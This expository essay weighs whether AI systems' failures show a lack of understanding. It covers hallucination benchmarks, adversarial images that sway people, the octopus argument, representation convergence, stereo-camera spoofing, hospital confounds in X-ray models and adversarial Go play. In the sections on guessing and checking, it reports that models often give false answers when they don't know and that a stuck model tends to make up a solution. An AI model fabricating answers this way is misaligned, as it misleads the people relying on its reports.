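In 2026, models solved several problems that nobody had solved before, which they could not have done by only repeating or slightly adapting what they had memorised. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 was about 5 per cent.

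Proofs of open problems are even stronger evidence, because no solution existed for a model to memorise. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof's construction is completely new. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Both proofs also have formal versions that a computer can check.

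These results also bear on meaning, because a proof has to respect every condition in the statement. A system that replaced a condition with a more familiar one, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the round table, would prove something else. A system that produces a long, correct proof of a new theorem has kept track of what the conditions imply. Pattern matching against known solutions may have helped, as it helps mathematicians, but it cannot explain the whole proof.

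The proofs do not show that the same systems are reliable on every altered problem. A mathematical system can make many attempts and discard those that fail a check, whereas a model that counts a dog's legs in a single short answer does neither. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes the effect of such checking on ten research problems in 2026. A basic model that gets stuck tends to stop or make up a solution, so developers use other models to find faults in its work and make it continue. The best system, which could use a group of models, solved six or seven of the problems.

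### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, uses a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience to measure guessing. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. The model mostly declines to answer the rest.

The early results in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) show that a model can know more answers than another and still be more likely to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the rest, or about 49 per cent of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 26 per cent of the rest, or about 22 per cent of all the questions. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, GPT-5 scores −10 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scores −6.

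A year later, leading models still differed greatly. Artificial Analysis measured rates of 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026, and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These models were all released within a short period, so the differences probably come more from how developers trained them to handle doubt than from how capable they are.

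The rate is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly on which it gives a false answer, and it is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are false. A model that knows 90 per cent of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest is wrong on 5.9 per cent of all questions, and about 6 per cent of the answers it gives are false. A model that knows 30 per cent and guesses wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest is wrong on 7.7 per cent of all questions, and about 20 per cent of its answers are false. A model that declined every question would get the best possible score of zero, much as a classifier that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples.

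Vision-language models also differ in how often they admit uncertainty. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested them on scientific figures. The quality scores for GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions were only 1.4 points apart, but the rates at which the two models admitted uncertainty differed by 63 percentage points. Lan and colleagues asked questions that a picture could not answer, such as what was inside a closed box, and offered "unknown" as one of four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "unknown" 58 per cent of the time, and the other five models chose it 11 to 29 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 25 per cent.

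### What has improved with scale

Errors caused by changed numbers have shrunk the most. Huang and colleagues note that a 2024 study found relative drops of 58 to 80 per cent when it changed the numbers in competition problems. On their own simple variations, most models lost only a few points and o1-mini lost none. In January 2026, *From Implicit to Explicit* found that three small open models still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the standard school problems. Extra training on the logical relations in a problem raised the accuracy of one, Llama 3.1 8B, from 52.9 to 79.6 per cent on GSM-Symbolic, so a model can improve without getting larger.

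For altered pictures, the effect of model size seems to have reversed. In the older model families that Vo and colleagues tested, larger versions gave the familiar answer more often. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share rose from 53 per cent with 7 billion parameters to 68 per cent with 72 billion. In most of the newer families in CounterCount, larger versions were more accurate and gave the familiar answer less often, although Gemma 3 was an exception. The best model in CounterCount, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, was right on only 64.6 per cent of the altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 17 points lower, although it is presumably larger.

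Small pixel changes still fool the newest vision-language models, and the wide range of guessing rates shows that greater ability alone does not make a model decline to answer when it should. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and confidence. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 became the first models in its comparison to beat the average young adult at telling AI-made portraits from real ones, but young adults were still better at judging when they were likely to be right.

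## What the failures show about understanding and reliability

A mistake does not by itself show that a person or a model hasn't learned the meaning of a word or category. People who know what a cat is still misread clear pictures when they are hurried or tired. Yet many people conclude that a model hasn't learned the meaning when it counts four legs on a five-legged dog or mistakes coloured static for a photograph of a dog. A person who made such mistakes would seem not to have understood the question. The conclusion assumes that anything that had learned the meaning would succeed. It is more plausible that it would succeed under suitable conditions, so most of the dispute is about which conditions are suitable.

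### Knowing something and showing it

Psychologists met this problem long ago with infants and animals. Their solution was to distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor motor control hides what they know. The distinction can also help confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

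Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. An example of adapting the task uses small patches cut from photographs. People's accuracy at recognising the object collapsed once the patch shrank past a critical size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the patches shown to both groups had been chosen using people's answers. When researchers chose patches using the networks' answers instead, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

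Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to label fooling images and other adversarial pictures using only a classifier's labels, so that they faced the same limits as the classifier. People picked the network's label more often than chance. Firestone infers that some of the network's answers are less strange than they look, because a classifier cannot answer that a picture resembles a crossword puzzle but isn't one. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a lot across people and pictures. It fell to nearly chance when they controlled for the choice of pictures and labels. The lack of a suitable label also doesn't fully explain the networks' errors, since new fooling images still fooled networks that had an extra category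 for them.

At least one difference between people and networks remained after Firestone's checks. Nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Neither blurred vision nor a missing label can explain this. Some researchers thought such tasks required feedback, connections that carry information from later layers back to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) that feedback may not be necessary. Firestone also mentions a solution that works by inefficient brute force, so the difference may lie in how many examples a network needs rather than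 in what it can compute.

Firestone also counts it in the networks' favour that they use shape once their training requires it. This shows that the design can support using shape, but not that the original network could do so, because retraining produces a different network. Retraining only the last layer, as Cutler and colleagues did, gives better evidence about the original because it leaves the earlier features unchanged.

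### Obstacles for language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide what a language model has learned:

- The test may require an unrelated skill. A model may give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied", yet pick the wrong one when a prompt asks which is better English.
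- The model may have too little computation, for instance because it must answer without reasoning step by step.
- One mechanism may interfere with another. Small networks that had already learned a general method for modular addition still made errors on new problems until further training removed the answers they had memorised.

Unequal instructions can make models look less capable than people. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback while the models had received no examples. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

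The failures on five-legged dogs look like interference. Vo and colleagues could read the number of legs from a small model's activations while the model kept answering "four". But interference excuses a failure only if overcoming it is not part of the skill. Following grammar does not require judging sentences on request, but counting what a picture shows does require setting aside the usual number. A model in which the usual number overrides the picture therefore lacks part of the skill, even though its activations contain the correct count.

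Without such a limit, the distinction between performance and competence could excuse any failure. The distinction still prevents some bad comparisons, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) still recommends it for testing AI. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a machine's success because its method is unfamiliar. A network that uses a strange but general method of addition can add, unlike one that looks up memorised sums. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related bias, the tendency to compare machines with an inflated idea of what people can do.

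### Patterns that people cannot see

Calling an answer a mistake also assumes that people's categories set the standard. The same training examples can fit several rules. In Wang's example, a flamingo belongs to one group and a tuna to another, so the rule could be bird versus fish, pink versus grey, or flies versus swims. A penguin goes with the flamingo under the first rule and with the tuna under the last.

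The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder by inventing the word "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Until that date, every green emerald is also grue, so the evidence supports both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) points out that Quine's answer gives people a reason to trust the features they notice, but doesn't show that other features are useless. Ilyas and colleagues had just found that networks can learn to classify ordinary photographs from patterns that people don't see.

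Buckner proposes that some of these patterns may be real features of the world. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. Networks that predict how proteins fold may likewise depend on patterns that span the whole molecule and that no chemist could take in.

Other patterns may be artifacts, which are useful for prediction but come from the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light source was, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner gives the example of cycling through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shapes he saw perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but they were not part of it.

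To tell features from artifacts, Buckner suggests finding out which design choices produce a pattern, checking whether very different methods also detect it, and changing it to see what effect that has. For example, if changing a pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is probably not a mere artifact.

This argument is stronger for scientific problems than for pictures of cats. Nobody knows in advance which features determine how a protein folds, so a network may find something that people have missed. But slightly changing each colour value in a photograph of a cat still leaves a picture of a cat, even if the new values form a pattern more common in pictures of dogs. The pattern may be good evidence of dogs in unaltered photographs, but it is not what "dog" means. Hidden features also don't explain every error, since Nakkiran's adversarial examples contained nothing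 that another network could use.

### Small changes that sway people

Human vision offers a very different method for Buckner's second check. If people also respond to a pattern that networks use, the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of networks.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures in ways that fooled ten networks at once. They first passed the pictures through a filter that imitated the blur of human peripheral vision. Each colour value could change by up to 32 of its 255 steps, which was visible but generally didn't change what an unhurried viewer would call the picture. Then 38 people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashing patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

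People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. They also made more than on control pictures with the same change turned upside down, so lower image quality alone cannot explain the effect. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane with a change designed to make networks answer "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the answer the change was designed to produce more often than chance.

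*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives effect sizes for an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and probably the same data. The error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher for the altered pictures than for the upside-down controls, a moderate standardised difference of 0.66. Another group, given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, were wrong on 13.5 per cent of altered pictures and 8.9 per cent of controls. Part of the effect may therefore come from changes that hid important details.

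The team's later experiments avoided this problem by using much smaller changes and no time limit. People saw two versions of one picture, such as an omelette. One was changed to make networks more likely to label it "cat", and the other was changed towards a different category, such as "truck". When asked which version looked more like a cat, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the first. When asked about trucks, their preference shifted towards the second. Averaged over changes of 2 to 16 steps, their choices matched the networks' about 56 per cent of the time.

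With changes of 2 steps, people followed the networks on 52 per cent of trials, while a network not used to design the changes did so on 85.3 per cent. If the change decided some trials and the rest were 50-50 guesses, it decided 4 per cent of trials for people and about 71 per cent for the network. The effect on people is tiny but real, because it appeared across several hundred people and several categories.

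These results suggest that some of the patterns are not unique to networks. Transformers and convolutional networks both predicted people's choices despite their different designs, and Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural pictures. Responding to such a pattern is therefore not evidence that a system lacks a concept. But people rarely misidentified single pictures, even after changes of 16 steps. They differ from the networks in how much weight they give the faint pattern when it conflicts with plain evidence, such as the visible outline of a cat.

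### Meaning without contact with the world

The arguments so far treat meaning as something a system can show by its answers. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, also require a connection to something outside language. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, and understanding as recovering that intent from the expression. They argue that a system cannot learn this relation from form (the text itself) alone, however much text it is trained on.

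In their best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies and takes the place of one of the speakers. It can keep up small talk, but if the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and can only reply with praise that suited similar messages before. If a bear is chasing her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot help. Bender and Koller tried this request on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

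Current models handle such requests far better, but this doesn't refute the argument, because their training also includes pictures, people's ratings of answers, and programs that the models run. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from such additional data. They apply the same reasoning to a programming language. A learner can't tell from code alone what a program does when it runs, but tests that pair inputs with outputs give the learner something to connect the code to.

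For the same reason, models' errors do not directly support the argument. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticises papers that cite Bender and Koller as if they had found a fault in particular models that a better training method might fix. Bender and Koller's claim is about what is possible in principle. By their definition, a text-only system would lack meaning even if it made no errors, although they expect text-only systems to fail eventually.

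Others reject the definition or the premise about text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the theory of meaning. If meaning is reference, which links a word to the thing it picks out, a text-only model has a problem. If meaning also includes what Gottlob Frege called sense, which is roughly the way an expression presents its object, a model's representations may carry some of it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that a language model could in principle come to understand language much as a person does, and questions whether there is any fundamental limit to what text can teach.

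### A mathematical limit on what a sentence reveals

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn part of the dispute into mathematics. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context, which covers everything else the speaker and listener share, including the earlier conversation. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after someone hears only the utterance is

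H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the context is known, and the second is the information that only the context supplies. Suppose an utterance fits four meanings equally well, and the context always settles which one is right. The uncertainty is then 2 bits, all of it in the second term. A person or model that sees only the utterance will guess right 25 per cent of the time, whatever the model's size or training. Cheng and Cotterell prove a general upper limit of this kind on accuracy, which also applies to continuous meanings such as colours.

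They tested the limit on television subtitles in Mandarin, where speakers often drop pronouns that are obvious from the situation. The pronoun was missing from 20.3 per cent of about 900,000 short utterances. According to the theory, the highest possible accuracy was about 93 per cent. Six language and vision-language models scored below that and did little better than a simple rule that used the pronoun in the sentence if there was one and otherwise guessed "I". The rule was right 85 per cent of the time.

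A person who read each subtitle without seeing the programme would face the same limit. The limit therefore reflects how much information a sentence contains, not whether its reader understands language. In ordinary use, a model also receives the earlier conversation, which Cheng and Cotterell count as context and excluded from their tests. They cite *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), which reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It proved that for some languages, no system can work out from text alone whether two expressions mean the same thing, even with unlimited data. Neither result implies that a model knows nothing about what a coconut is.

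### Whether networks converge on one representation

Text might contain more about the world than the octopus story suggests. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses similar evidence against the octopus argument. A mapping from a language model's representations of words to a vision model's representations can retrieve the right visual concepts.

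*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) mentions a result in which researchers aligned text and picture representations without a single matched pair. This weakens a possible objection that someone first has to tell the system which word goes with which picture. It also bears on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, where a system learns from English text and a pile of unlabelled photographs with nothing to connect the two. The structures of the text and picture representations can apparently be similar enough to connect them. Matching them is still much easier than answering a question such as how many dogs in a photograph are jumping.

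Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence for convergence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They argued that some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even without real convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 have 2,304, so the larger networks have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues estimated what scores chance would produce and corrected for them.

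After the correction, they found little evidence that the overall arrangement of representations converges, but networks still agreed increasingly on which items are close neighbours. For example, two networks might both place "cat" nearest to "dog" and "rabbit" while disagreeing about how far it is from "lorry". Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the evidence of overall convergence, so the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of close neighbours and of overall arrangement differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

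Comparisons with brains are also evidence against full convergence. According to Mineault, vision networks explain only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in high-level visual cortex, and this share has barely changed in ten years. Predicting a network's features from brain activity is also harder than predicting brain activity from the network's features, which suggests that networks use features the brain lacks. The features of adversarially trained networks are easier to predict from brain activity, so some of the extra features may be the fragile ones that adversarial examples exploit.

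Even strong convergence between networks' representations would be only indirect evidence of understanding. Networks that learn from similar photographs can converge on the same shortcut, and adversarial examples often transfer because networks share weaknesses. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that, without an account of what makes a representation stand for one thing and not another, a match between two networks could come from a spurious correlation. It suggests studying how systems use their representations in tasks, which again means studying their behaviour.

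### What a test score leaves out

People who rely on a system need to know how it performs in use, even if it could do better. When a car brakes for no reason, the network's ability to recognise the object under better conditions does not make the passenger any safer.

An ordinary accuracy score cannot answer the passenger's question by itself. Suppose a system is wrong on 2 per cent of familiar inputs and on 60 per cent of inputs that fall into gaps in its training. If q is the share of gap inputs in use, the total error is

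0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q.

| Share of gap inputs | Total error | Share of all errors that come from gap inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 23% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 77% |
| 100%, chosen by an opponent | 60% | 100% |

The system is the same in every row. A test set drawn from the training distribution measures only the rate in the first row, or something close to it. Even if 1 per cent of the test set were gap inputs, the difference between 2.0 and 2.6 per cent would be easy to miss, because with 1,000 test inputs the standard error of the measured rate is more than 0.4 percentage points.

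The last row assumes that the opponent picks gap inputs blindly. An opponent who can try inputs on the system first will do better. At 60 per cent per attempt, three independent attempts give a 93.6 per cent chance of at least one success. A supervisor can lower these figures if it detects gap inputs and sends them to a person.

### Three failures and a success

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a weakness in systems that estimate distance with two cameras. The system finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it shifts between them. The distance is the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a point that shifts 15 pixels is 20 metres away. If the surface has stripes that repeat every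 15 pixels, the system may match a stripe in one picture with the neighbouring stripe in the other, measure a shift of 30 pixels and place the surface at 10 metres.

Sara Rampazzi's team projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a car. The pattern made a self-driving system underestimate its distance to part of the car by enough to trigger automatic braking. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Conventional algorithms have the same weakness as neural networks, so it comes from the method of measuring distance and not only from what a network has learned. The team therefore changed the algorithms and models instead of just adding more training examples, and tested the changes in simulations and on a real vehicle.

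In medical imaging, a network can learn which hospital took a picture. John Zech and colleagues showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from another, and a network could tell the two systems' X-rays apart almost perfectly. The researchers trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from both systems and measured the probability that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. This probability was 0.93 for new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 for X-rays from a third. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone would have given 0.86 for the first two.

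Very high ability does not prevent such failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. Its main method was to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then slowly surround it. KataGo tended to defend the ring too late. Human experts learned to win in the same way without a computer's help, and training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness.

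Neural networks have succeeded on a large scale in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. An AI system marked suspicious areas in each examination and rated the risk, which helped to decide whether one or two radiologists would read the examination. Radiologists with this support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI support, but that difference could have been due to chance.

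### Where the success differs from the failures

| | Inputs similar to training? | Does anyone choose inputs to cause errors? | Who acts on the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from two cameras | Not always, as roads contain repeated patterns | Possible but not necessary | The vehicle, within moments |
| Pneumonia at a third hospital | Less than at the first two | No | Nobody, as this was a research test |
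| Go | No, the opponent creates unusual positions | Yes | The program itself |
| Breast screening | Probably, as clinics take standard views | No | Radiologists |

Screening differs from the failures in several ways, so four cases cannot show which difference matters most. The pneumonia result suggests that a change in the source of the data can be enough to cause failure, since nobody tried to fool that network. The Go result suggests that the opponent also matters, because the program is superhuman against people who play normally but loses to much weaker players who know its flaw.

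The Swedish trial is much stronger evidence for the screening software than a high score like the pneumonia detector's would have been. The trial tested radiologists and software together against the existing practice, on the women they would actually screen. The pneumonia detector earned its score on data from the same sources as its training data, so the score could not reveal that the detector might depend on the hospital.

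The trial did not test whether the software has learned what a tumour is. The software may use cues that no radiologist would accept as part of what makes something a tumour, and it can still be useful as long as those cues keep predicting cancer and radiologists make the decision. With a new scanner or a different group of patients, the cues could stop predicting cancer without any sign in the software's output. A clinic that changes its equipment therefore needs to measure the results again, even if the software stays the same.
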